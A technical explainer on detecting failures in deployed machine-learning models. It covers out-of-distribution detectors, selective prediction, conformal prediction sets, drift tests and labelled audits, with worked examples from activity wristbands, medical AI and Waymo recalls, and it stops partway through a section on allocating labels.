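Randomly choosing who gets a follow-up gives cleaner data than ordinary hospital records do. Feng and colleagues consider both sources, along with three standards for the model. The monitor could check average performance, performance in chosen groups, or whether the predicted risk is too extreme for any kind of patient. The last check is the most sensitive, but its alarms may concern only a tiny group or a fault the model had from the start.

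A hospital could instead keep a small group of patients on standard care regardless of the model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that such a group provides unbiased outcomes but is difficult to set up for models that predict readmission or death. Doctors would have to ignore a warning that might save someone's life. The review also describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a method designed to distinguish changes in the data caused by the model from changes with other causes.

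Developers may not know whether a model's predictions affect the outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a yes-or-no test for this, which involves intervening on a set number of cases. The result can change as people start to trust the model or stop acting on its predictions, so developers would have to repeat the test while the model is in use.

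## Deciding on each input as it arrives

A monitor that compares batches of inputs or waits for labels can only protect later users. Software can also check each input as it arrives, then show the model's answer, withhold it or offer several possible answers. Developers set the thresholds for these checks before release, mostly from held-out data, so a threshold can become wrong when inputs after release differ from that data.

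### Scores for unusual inputs

An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how unlike the training data an input seems. The simplest kind uses the model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any answer, and treats low confidence as a sign of an unusual input. Another kind uses the *features* that a neural network computes before it chooses an answer. Developers find the average features μ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For an input with features z, the squared *Mahalanobis distance* is

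d² = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

A difference between an input and the training examples counts for more in a direction where those examples vary little. Developers then set a threshold that, say, 95% of ordinary held-out inputs pass.

A rare but valid input can also pass the detector. When someone pushes a pushchair, their wrist is almost as still as when they sit, so the features may be close to the average for "rest" and the model may be confident in that answer. The detector measures resemblance or confidence, not how many similar examples the model learned from. Pal and colleagues also point out that a system can have few out-of-distribution inputs and still have many under-supported states.

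Better scores may not solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a classifier only rewards features that help separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. With 14 models trained on ImageNet, confidence-based thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted an average of more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

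Detectors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting valid inputs. Li and colleagues found that models were less confident about ordinary photographs that contained several objects. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) describes detectors that reject valid inputs from rare classes while accepting out-of-distribution inputs as members of common classes.

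In use, a harmless change such as new lighting can push far more than 5% of ordinary inputs past the threshold. Developers usually want the model to stay accurate despite such changes, but the better it does this, the less its confidence helps to detect them. Li and colleagues trained a model to have low confidence on outliers. Detection improved on most tests with new classes, but accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

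### Looking up an input's training support

The software can detect the pushchair cases more directly by counting training examples. It works out which state an input belongs to, looks up that state's training support, and warns if that support is below τ. The state can't include the activity, because that is what the model predicts, but it can include wrist swing and step rhythm, which the wristband can measure. If the four pushchair examples are the only ones that combine a still wrist with steps, the support for that state is far below the 121 examples needed for a 15% error rate on the earlier learning curve.

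For inputs without natural categories, *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) proposes a method that finds the input's nearest training examples. If these are far away, the data probably doesn't represent the input. If they are close but have different labels, the right answer is uncertain. The method expresses both problems as probabilities and combines them into a "distrust" score. A judge who ignores a model's prediction about a bail request could then explain why, for example because the data contained too few similar people. In tests on several data sets and types of model, predictions with higher distrust scores were more often wrong. A small regression model can estimate the scores, so a device doesn't need to store the training data.

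The counts stay correct after release because the training data doesn't change. If more wearers push pushchairs, the software gives more warnings. But it doesn't warn when the manufacturer reclassifies stair climbing, which has plenty of examples, or when new inputs differ in a factor that nobody recorded. It also warns about inputs that the model handles well despite having few training examples of them.

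### Declining to answer

In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers can use a limited number of labels to certify that at least 90% of the answers given are right.

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for test cases, but it allows more errors. If the model answers 179 held-out inputs at some threshold and gets no more than 11 wrong, the developers can certify that threshold with 95% confidence. A model whose true error rate is 5% would pass 80% of the time.

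Separate certificates for many groups need far more data. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 5% in each, each group needs 450 answered examples to have the same chance of passing. If the true error rate is 9%, each needs 13,407. Developers who want a certificate for every rare state will therefore often have to merge states or leave some unanswered. They must also fix the groups and the order for testing thresholds before looking at the certification labels.

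A model's confidence often doesn't fall when it makes more errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for geographic data, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on clean data. The benefit shrank to zero as the data shifted further, and the most overconfident models became less accurate on the remaining predictions. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that Gemini's confidence changed only modestly when the model received a third as many video frames.

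In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options, as when routing a support ticket. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given, under several kinds of shift. A certified threshold on a score that combined several signs of uncertainty missed this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, depending on the model. A threshold certified the same way on the highest probability alone missed it in 5 to 15. They left distance from the reference data out of the combined score because some distant inputs were easy, while the models got some nearby ones confidently wrong.

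### A certificate when the requests change

Priye and colleagues used CLINC150, a public set of requests to a digital assistant, to test how reliable certificates are after a shift. A model sorts each request by what the user wants. Some requests are *out of scope*, meaning they match none of the assistant's functions. The researchers trained five models and repeated the test 30 times with each. They aimed for a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least 90% of the answers the model gave would be right.

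Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the original evaluation data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision at the old thresholds was only 75.3%, so about one answer in four was wrong, compared with the promised maximum of one in ten.

This is label shift, and developers who know the new share of out-of-scope requests can correct for it. They discard labelled examples at random until the rest match the new mix, then choose the thresholds again. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% by discarding only in-scope requests would leave about a fifth of the examples, which makes certification harder. Developers who don't know the new share can estimate the correction with a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones.

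The researchers also simulated concept drift by turning some confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the requests, so only new labels could help:

| Change | Remedy | Precision | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact reweighting | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated reweighting | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept drift, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
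| Concept drift, 10% severity | New labels | No certificate | 0% |

With exact reweighting, the model would answer about 455 of 1,000 requests and get 30 wrong. With estimated reweighting, it would answer about 687 and get 91 wrong. More than a quarter of the extra answers would be wrong, and the precision would still miss the target.

One monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, rarely detected small changes. When concept drift had a severity of 2.5%, it detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. A change that small might not break a 90% guarantee on its own, but several could accumulate before anyone noticed.

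A guarantee issued before release should therefore name the mix of inputs it applies to. Developers can prepare for some changes by certifying a threshold in advance for each of several shares of out-of-scope requests, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. Labelling 300 random requests after release would then measure a 30% share to within about five percentage points, which is precise enough to choose between the thresholds. The guarantee would still hold, but at a 30% share the assistant would answer fewer than half of the requests. Developers cannot prepare for concept drift this way, so they have to renew the guarantee with fresh labels even when the monitor has raised no alarm.

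### Sets of possible answers

Instead of declining, a model can return several candidate answers. Conformal prediction chooses them in three steps:

1. For each of n labelled held-out examples, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the share of sets that may miss the right answer.
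3. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A wristband reading with probabilities of 70% for rest, 25% for walking and 5% for exercise would get the set "rest or walking". The guarantee holds if the new example is exchangeable with the other 99, because its score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks.

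The common states supply most of the held-out examples and so largely determine the threshold. In a thin state, the model may often give the right answer a probability too low to pass. Suppose that 10% of inputs are in thin states, where the sets contain the right answer only 60% of the time. The overall rate can still be

0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%

The guarantee holds overall, but four in ten people in thin states get a set that doesn't contain the right answer. If the share of inputs from thin states rises to 30%, the overall share of sets containing the right answer falls to about 83%.

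Small groups have the least protection. If a group makes up a share π of inputs, its prediction sets may contain the right answer at a rate as low as 1 − α/π. With a 90% overall guarantee, a group that makes up half of the inputs must have a rate of at least 80%, but a group that makes up a tenth or less has no minimum. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that prediction sets for a dataset of skin images met the overall guarantee, but contained the right answer less often than the guaranteed rate for melanoma and more often for ordinary moles.

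Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each group, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out examples per group. With fewer, the position in step 2 is beyond the end of the list, so the strict method returns every possible answer. Using the largest observed score instead lowers the guarantee to n/(n + 1), which is 80% with four examples.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, compared shared and separate thresholds for forecasting Alzheimer's biomarkers as ranges of values rather than sets of answers. For patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 96% of the time with a shared threshold, but only 58% with separate ones. For patients with the most severe symptoms, the rates were 88% and 73%. At least one of the two methods fell short for the high-risk group in 57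 of 68 comparisons. The researchers fixed nearly all the shortfalls by reusing patients across several calibration rounds and keeping each group's range at least as wide as the shared one.

With thousands of classes, using a separate threshold for each can make the prediction sets too large to be useful. For tasks such as identifying plants, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes a threshold between the shared one and the class's own.

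### Answers that nobody has listed

Ordinary conformal prediction can't return an answer that is missing from its list. If 15% of the people in front of a face-recognition camera are new to the system, its sets can contain the right name at most 85% of the time. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add a "joker" that stands for every unseen label. A set may omit it if there is enough evidence that the label isn't new. The simplest test uses

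(f₁ + 1) / (n + 1)

which is almost the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass. With 40 labels seen once among 1,000 examples, the result is 4.1%. If the developers have reserved five points of their permitted misses for new labels, they can leave the joker out of every set. Otherwise, the software can compare the input's features with those of examples whose labels appeared only once. In tests on photographs of celebrities, the ordinary method fell short of an 80% promise when labelled photographs were scarce, while the new method met it.

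Noorani and colleagues extend the idea to a language model's repeated replies to one question, and use another language model to group replies with the same meaning. Suppose ten replies to a maths problem give 42 six times, 40 twice, and 36 and 48 once each. Two answers appear only once each, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

One more reply would reduce this missing mass by an estimated 2f₂/t², where f₂ is the number of answers seen twice and t is the number of replies. Here that is 2 × 1/100, or two percentage points. The software stops asking when the expected reduction falls below a limit that the developers choose to fit their budget.

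The possible answers are then the four numbers and the label "everything else". Each number's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, while "everything else" scores 2 minus the missing mass, or 1.8. Questions with known answers set the threshold as before. If a question's right answer never came up, the question gets the score for "everything else". A threshold of 1.5 would return just the four numbers, and one of 1.8 or more would add "everything else".

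On 300 school maths problems with a 95% promise, 16% of the sets included "everything else", compared with 61% and 70% for two earlier methods that used the same average number of replies. Noorani and colleagues had added the label to both earlier methods. On questions about dates, with a 70% promise, the difference was smaller, at 25% compared with 32% and 51%.

A set that includes "everything else" always counts as containing the right answer, so a method can meet its guarantee with sets that are of little use. The missing mass also measures how likely the model is to give an answer it hasn't given yet, whether or not that answer is true. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero. Using questions with known answers corrects for such mistakes on average, as long as future questions resemble them, but the sets for a rare kind of question can still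 miss the right answer far more often than the guaranteed rate.

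## Which failures each check can detect

Suppose a company releases one yes-or-no model in four places. Two common states each make up 45% of the inputs and have plenty of training examples. The other 10% of inputs fall in many under-supported states. On held-out data, the model is right 98% of the time in each common state and 60% of the time in the under-supported ones, or 94.2% overall. After release:

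- **Case 1:** Nothing changes.
- **Case 2:** The common states' shares go from 45% each to 65% and 25%.
- **Case 3:** The share of inputs from under-supported states rises from 10% to 25%, and the common states shrink equally.
- **Case 4:** The inputs stay the same, but the right answer flips for a fifth of the inputs in one common state.

This table gives the result of each check, assuming the windows are large enough that chance differences are small. The *live under-support rate* is the share of deployment inputs that fall in under-supported states.

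| Check | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-spot mass, before release | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Held-out accuracy, before release | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Shift test on inputs | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Live under-support rate | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Accuracy from labelled outcomes | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.5% | 85.6% |

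The index is higher in Case 2, where accuracy stays the same, than in Case 3, where it falls by almost six points. No alarm threshold on this index could flag Case 3 without also flagging Case 2. The live under-support rate separates Cases 2 and 3, but it is the same in Case 4 as in Case 1.

Case 4 affects 9% of all inputs. The model's accuracy on those inputs drops from 98% to 2%, which lowers overall accuracy by 8.6 points. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 80 randomly chosen labelled cases would give the company an 80% chance of detecting this drop. The smaller drop in Case 3 would take about 160.

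### Case 1: weak from the start

Shift tests should not raise an alarm in Case 1, because the inputs haven't shifted, even though the model gets 40% of the inputs in under-supported states wrong. In practice they may raise one anyway. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that the population stability index often raised false alarms with fewer than about 200 inputs. Such an alarm would lead developers to look for a change that hadn't happened.

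Labelled outcomes reveal the weakness only if developers use the right test. Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing whether performance has fallen since release and whether it meets a required minimum. In Case 1, performance hasn't fallen, so the model passes the first test. If the company requires 90% accuracy, the model also passes the second test overall, but fails it in the under-supported states.

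A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has some of the features of Case 1. Road works are normal but fairly uncommon on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. A company safety committee began reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

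On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered construction lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and had updated the affected vehicles by 29 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with software from as early as March 2022.

Reviews of individual events revealed the problem, four years after the earliest date in the recall. The report doesn't give the number of training examples, so too little data may not have been the cause. Waymo also blamed the software for giving other freeway hazards priority over construction zones. The two groups of events show why a list of intended conditions needs detail, since a single entry for "construction zone" would not separate a closed ramp from a gap between cones.

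### Case 2: a change in the mix

Case 2 is harmless only because the model is equally accurate in both common states. If it were 99% accurate in the state that grew and 97% accurate in the other, overall accuracy would rise to 94.6%. If those figures were reversed, overall accuracy would fall to 93.8%. Tests on inputs would give the same result in all of these situations.

A breast-screening trial came close to Case 2, with one important difference. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model silently on images from 2023 at 12 sites in London. They had set its thresholds on data from 2016. The model ranked cancers above normal cases equally well in both periods, with an AUC of 0.98.

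However, at the old thresholds the model would have called back far too many women for further tests. After about two weeks, its call-back rates at the two screening services were 11.3% and 12.3%, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. An AUC could not have revealed this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Because the trial was silent, no patients received the extra call-backs.

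The researchers noticed the change from the model's outputs, without knowing which women had cancer. Waiting to find out would have taken much longer. The trial's 9,266 cases included only 73 cancers found at screening, and the earlier retrospective study had needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that screening missed. Call-back rates varied from week to week, which makes smaller changes hard to detect.

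Newer equipment may have contributed to the change. In the retrospective data, the model called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. Only 4% of the cases came from the newer scanner, so its higher rate barely affected the overall rate.

### Case 3: a surge of rare inputs

In Case 3, the company can detect the problem before any labels arrive, because the live under-support rate more than doubles. If the model refers every input from an under-supported state to a person, referrals rise from 100 to 250 per 1,000 inputs. If staff can handle only 100 per 1,000 inputs, their backlog will keep growing.

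Waymo had a similar problem on a Saturday in December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service while the outage continued.

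The cars' checks on individual inputs detected an unusual situation and triggered requests for help, but the system for answering those requests couldn't handle so many at once. Waymo had set up that system early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. Simulating a surge in requests might have revealed this limit, but counting training examples would not have. The outage resembles Case 3 in its inputs, but Waymo doesn't give an error rate for the crossings, so we can't tell whether the accuracy was also similar.

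### Case 4: different answers to the same inputs

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, tested MedLog, a system that records each use of a medical model and links it to the outcome where possible. In New York, it logged 2.9 million records over 244 days for a model that predicts whether patients will attend hospital appointments. The records showed that the model did worse during severe weather, when patients who would usually keep an appointment may miss it.

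If the model doesn't receive the weather as an input, a storm is an example of Case 4, because the same patient with the same appointment becomes less likely to attend. Monitoring the model's inputs would show nothing unusual, but attendance records would reveal the errors within a day. If the model does receive the weather, storms may be rare inputs, as in Case 3. Attendance returns to normal when the storm ends, so an average over several months could hide the errors.

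### A new version of the model

A software update can produce the same pattern as Case 4 even when the inputs and right answers haven't changed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as being in its way and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

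Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September 2025 and traced the first known event to 22 September. In October, its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the event rate. They installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. A shift test on camera images would have missed the fault because the buses looked the same as before. Replaying stored encounters with school buses through the old and new versions might have revealed it before release.

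The media and police also noticed incidents. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened. Police citations were another source of labels, and Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault.

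Outcomes also showed that the problem continued after the fix. According to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, most incidents reported during the investigation happened after 17 November 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

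At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A monitor that treated remote workers' answers as correct labels would have counted this decision as right. Video, which did not depend on the worker's answer, showed the mistake.

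Too little data may also have contributed. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes Waymo as saying it had met with the Austin school district about collecting data on different light patterns.

### Failures outside the four cases

**Changes inside a coarse state.** Suppose a common state contains an unusual kind of input that the developers haven't separated from the rest. These inputs make up 3% of the state, and the model is right on 60% of them. If they grow to a third of the state, overall accuracy falls from 94.2% to about 89%, but the state's share stays at 45% and the live under-support rate at 10%.

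A shift test can detect this change if it uses features that distinguish the unusual inputs. In an example from *FMMO* (2026), testing features one at a time missed a subtle change in people's ages. Dolin and colleagues suggest using labels, when available, to test for a change in the joint distribution of inputs and prediction correctness. This test can reveal new errors in one group even if average accuracy is stable.

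**Broken or outdated data.** *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* warns that new analysers, new batches of chemicals and changes in coding can all alter a model's inputs. It recommends monitoring missing values and the rate of each output as well as accuracy. The live under-support rate can be misleading because a fault that produces strange combinations of values will raise it, but one that fills gaps with a common default may lower it. For example, data from a wristband with a stuck sensor may look like data from someone sitting still.

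Outdated values are harder to notice because each one looks normal. Noori and colleagues found this problem in an intensive-care model in Bern that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. The longer it had been since a patient's last laboratory test, the lower the risk the model predicted, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Staff at the bedside couldn't see this pattern. A monitor that records the age of results can detect an increase in outdated ones, but if results have always been this old, only a check of outcomes can detect the harm.

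**Wrong training labels.** Suppose annotators mislabeled a fifth of the examples in one common state, and the model learned their mistakes. Its true accuracy would be 85.6% from the first day, as in Case 4, but it would score 94.2% on held-out data with the same mistakes. Counts of training examples would look healthy, and no monitor would detect a change. Developers can check for this before release by having an independent expert relabel some examples. If 9% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong label.

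**Feedback from the model's own decisions.** Using a model can remove the labels that would reveal its errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals can't compare a model's reports with radiologists' reports if radiologists no longer read the same X-rays. If the model in Case 4 answers "no" for the whole affected state and staff check only its "yes" answers, none of the new errors will appear in the measured accuracy. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the model calls normal. In the affected state, the model is now wrong 21% of the time, so a random audit of 50 answers there would find about ten errors.

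### Checks compared

In this table, "detects" means that a check can find the failure given enough suitable data, though it may take a long time. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for clinical risk models, added 48 artificial shifts to patient data. At one threshold, its monitor detected 40 of them after an average of about 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms. Raising the threshold from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms to less than a fifth but increased the average delay from about 1,800 patients to 3,400.

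| | Coverage check | Held-out test | Shift test on inputs | Live under-support rate | Labelled outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | Training data, ideally with a list of intended conditions | Labelled examples kept out of training | Reference sample and recent inputs | Training counts and recent inputs | Predictions and right answers |
| **Earliest time available** | Before release | Before release | When the first window is full | From the first inputs | After the label delay |
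| **Too few examples from the start (Case 1)** | Detects, if the states are fine enough | Detects, if scored by state | Misses | Detects | Detects, if scored by state |
| **Harmless change in the mix (Case 2)** | No warning | No warning | Raises an unnecessary alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| **More under-supported inputs (Case 3)** | Identifies the weak states, but not the increase | Measures the weakness, but not the increase | Detects | Detects | Detects |
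| **Changed answers (Case 4)** | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| **Change inside a coarse state** | Misses | Misses | Detects, if the features differ | Misses | Detects |
| **Broken data feed** | Misses | Misses | Often detects | May rise or fall | Detects, if it causes errors |
| **Wrong training labels** | Misses | Misses, if its labels share the mistakes | Misses | Misses | Detects, if the labels are independent |
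| **Faulty new version** | Misses | Detects, if the test includes the affected situation | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| **Feedback that removes labels** | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless staff label a random sample |

A company can run shift tests and compute live under-support rates before release if it already has inputs from where it will use the model. Tests on the model's outputs may also detect a faulty new version, because its answers can change even when the inputs don't.

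### Why no single source of data is enough

The company has the same training and held-out data in all four cases, so every check based only on that data gives the same result in each. A forecast of 94.2% accuracy would be right in Cases 1 and 2, 5.7 points too high in Case 3 and 8.6 points too high in Case 4. Ten times as much data from the same source would make the 94.2% estimate more precise, but it would not show which case will occur. The company can calculate how a given rise in under-supported inputs would affect accuracy, but it can't learn from the training data whether that rise will happen.

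Deployment inputs show what people are sending to the model, but not the correct answers. Cases 1 and 4 have identical inputs, so any accuracy estimate based on inputs alone must be wrong by at least 4.3 points in one of them. This is a simple instance of the impossibility result that Garg and colleagues proved.

People sometimes know about a change that neither kind of data can reveal. For example, the wristband's manufacturer knew when stair climbing would start to count as exercise. Before that date, its developers could have relabelled their held-out examples under the new rule and measured how much errors would rise.

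## A workflow that combines coverage checks and monitoring

Pal and colleagues describe their workflow of coverage checks before release and shift monitoring afterwards in only one sentence. They don't explain which numbers to carry from one stage to the next or how to respond to an alarm, and they leave adaptive monitoring to future work. A shift test alone is also not enough after release, because it raises the same alarm in Cases 2 and 3 and none in Case 4.

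The procedure below is an unpublished proposal for the missing parts and has not been tested as a whole. It combines techniques from earlier sections with two checks after release: the live under-support rate and a regular audit of labelled cases. The figures are worked examples.

The idea of linking the stages is older than blind-spot mass. Lavin and colleagues divide a project into levels, from first ideas to a deployed product, with a review at the end of each. The review of an early prototype can reveal gaps in data coverage for the team to fix at the next level, where real and representative data becomes essential. Reviewers could use an estimate of blind-spot mass to discuss those gaps quantitatively.

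### Before release

Developers should define the states and choose τ before they see any results. Software must be able to work out an input's state without knowing the right answer, or the definition won't work after release. Pal and colleagues' most detailed PAMAP2 states would not meet this requirement, because they include the wearer's activity. Without the activity, at most 18 combinations of tilt and energy remain, averaging 85 windows each, and the data looks much better covered.

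Using the model's own prediction in place of the actual activity would be a mistake. If the wristband labelled a pushchair walk "rest", the software would count the walk among thousands of well-supported examples of rest.

The borders between states also have to stay fixed. Pal and colleagues chose their energy levels so that each held a third of the windows. If monitoring software recalculated those borders for every batch, each level would always hold about a third of the inputs, however much people's movements had changed.

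The developers next forecast how often inputs will fall in under-supported states, which requires no labels. If the training data is a random sample of real use, they can use Good–Turing estimation. If they deliberately recorded some conditions, they should take only the support counts from the training data and get the frequencies from another source, such as a silent trial or replayed traffic. For example, if 100 of 1,000 independent inputs from a trial fall in states with fewer than τ training examples, the forecast is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 12%.

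Observed training frequencies are a poor forecast. In the earlier example, they gave 7%, while Good–Turing gave 10%. If the true rate is 10% and the developers set their monitor's baseline to 7%, the monitor has an 80% chance of raising an alarm over the first 500 or so inputs, even though nothing has changed.

If the forecast is too high, Pal and colleagues recommend collecting more data in the thin states or reducing the number of states. Developers can also narrow the intended use or have the model decline to answer. This table compares the options for the company from the four cases, whose model is right 98% of the time in common states and 60% of the time in under-supported ones.

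| Decision | Result per 1,000 original inputs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model as it is | 58 errors | Users can tolerate 40% errors on some kinds of input |
| Collect enough data for half of the thin inputs | 39 errors | The model becomes as accurate on them as on common inputs |
| Merge states without changing the model | 58 errors | Nothing, because the errors stay the same |
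| Exclude half of the thin inputs from the intended use | 38 errors on 950 inputs | Something keeps the excluded inputs out |
| Refer all thin inputs to staff | 18 errors by the model, 100 referrals | There are enough staff, even during a surge |

Merging states could reduce the blind-spot mass to zero without preventing any errors. Developers should merge states only after testing that the model performs about equally well in them. Normalisation, by contrast, changes the model's input. For example, Pal and colleagues suggest rescaling recordings of walking so that slow and fast steps look alike. Examples of one can then help the model with the other, so errors may fall.

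Collecting data works best when a few states supply most of the thin inputs. Developers can rank the states they know by how often each occurs, how often the model gets it wrong and how much harm an error does. They can't rank states that nobody has seen, so the practical choices for those are to decline or to accept the risk.

A restriction on use needs a way to enforce it. A hospital can stop its software from sending children's scans to a model meant for adults. The wristband's manufacturer could write "not for use with pushchairs" in the manual, but most parents wouldn't read it, so the developers should keep counting inputs from people pushing pushchairs.

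When the company decides to release the model, it should save:

- the version of the model and the state definition, including the exact borders between states
- the number of training examples in each state, and τ
- a reference sample of inputs from outside the training data
- the forecast under-support rate, with its interval
- held-out accuracy in the common states and in the thin ones
- the alarm thresholds, and the name of whoever has to respond

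Lavin and colleagues' framework has a similar document, the "TRL Card", which a team starts at the first level and updates as the project develops. Recording the thresholds before release also makes it harder to dismiss an alarm later by changing them.

### Tracking the live under-support rate

After release, the developers can compare the live under-support rate with the forecast without waiting for labels, because both measure the share of inputs that fall in under-supported states.

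The number of inputs they need depends on the size of the rise. For a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it is roughly

n = [1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the forecast and p₁ is the new rate. With a forecast of 10%, and the accuracy of the company's model unchanged within each group, the results are:

| New under-support rate | Expected overall accuracy | Independent inputs needed |
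|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88.5% | About 33 |
| 20% | 90.4% | About 69 |
| 15% | 92.3% | About 250 |
| 13% | 93.1% | About 670 |
| 12% | 93.4% | About 1,470 |
| 11% | 93.8% | About 5,700 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for very small samples. An exact rule for the first row is to check 40 inputs and raise an alarm if eight or more fall in under-supported states. This rule gives a false alarm 4% of the time and detects a rise to 25% about 82% of the time.

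The company can use the middle column to decide which rise is worth detecting. If it wants to catch a loss of one percentage point of accuracy, it has to look for a rise to about 13%. Detecting a rise to 11%, which corresponds to a loss of less than half a point, would take more than eight times as many inputs.

The figure of 1,470 is also optimistic because it assumes the 10% forecast is exact. A forecast from 1,000 examples has a standard error of about one percentage point. If the true rate was 11% all along, a monitor that uses 10% as its baseline will eventually report a rise that never happened. Allowing for errors in the forecast, the test with 1,470 inputs has a false-alarm rate of about 15%, not 5%.

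The company could raise the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5%, but the test would then miss more real changes. Even with unlimited inputs after release, it would detect a rise from 10% to 12% only about two-thirds of the time, because more live data doesn't make the old forecast more precise. To detect it 80% of the time, the company would need about 3,000 inputs before release and another 3,000 afterwards. The forecast's error matters much less for the rise to 25%, because one point is small compared with a change of 15 points.

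All these numbers require independent inputs, so 1,470 wristband readings should come from about 1,470 wearers. If the developers want to check every day, they can use the betting tests described earlier, because each input gives a yes-or-no result. They could bet against a rate of 12%, the upper end of the forecast's interval, to avoid most false alarms caused by an inaccurate forecast, but they will then miss small rises.

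The software should also record which states account for a rise in the rate, and count inputs from never-seen states separately. If most of the extra inputs combine a still wrist with the rhythm of steps, wearers have probably found a new use for the product. If the extra inputs are scattered over hundreds of strange combinations, a faulty sensor is more likely. A sudden fall in the rate also needs checking, because some data faults lower it.

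### Dividing the labelling effort

Neither the shift test nor the live under-support rate can detect a change in the right answers if the inputs stay the same, so the company also needs labelled cases. Solozobov recommends periodic audits with labels for this reason.

If labels are expensive, choosing cases purely at random is wasteful. A better rule, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, gives each group of states a share of the labels in proportion to

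share of inputs × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))

The square root measures how much results vary within the group. If the model is nearly always right, a few labels are enough to estimate its accuracy well. For the company's model:

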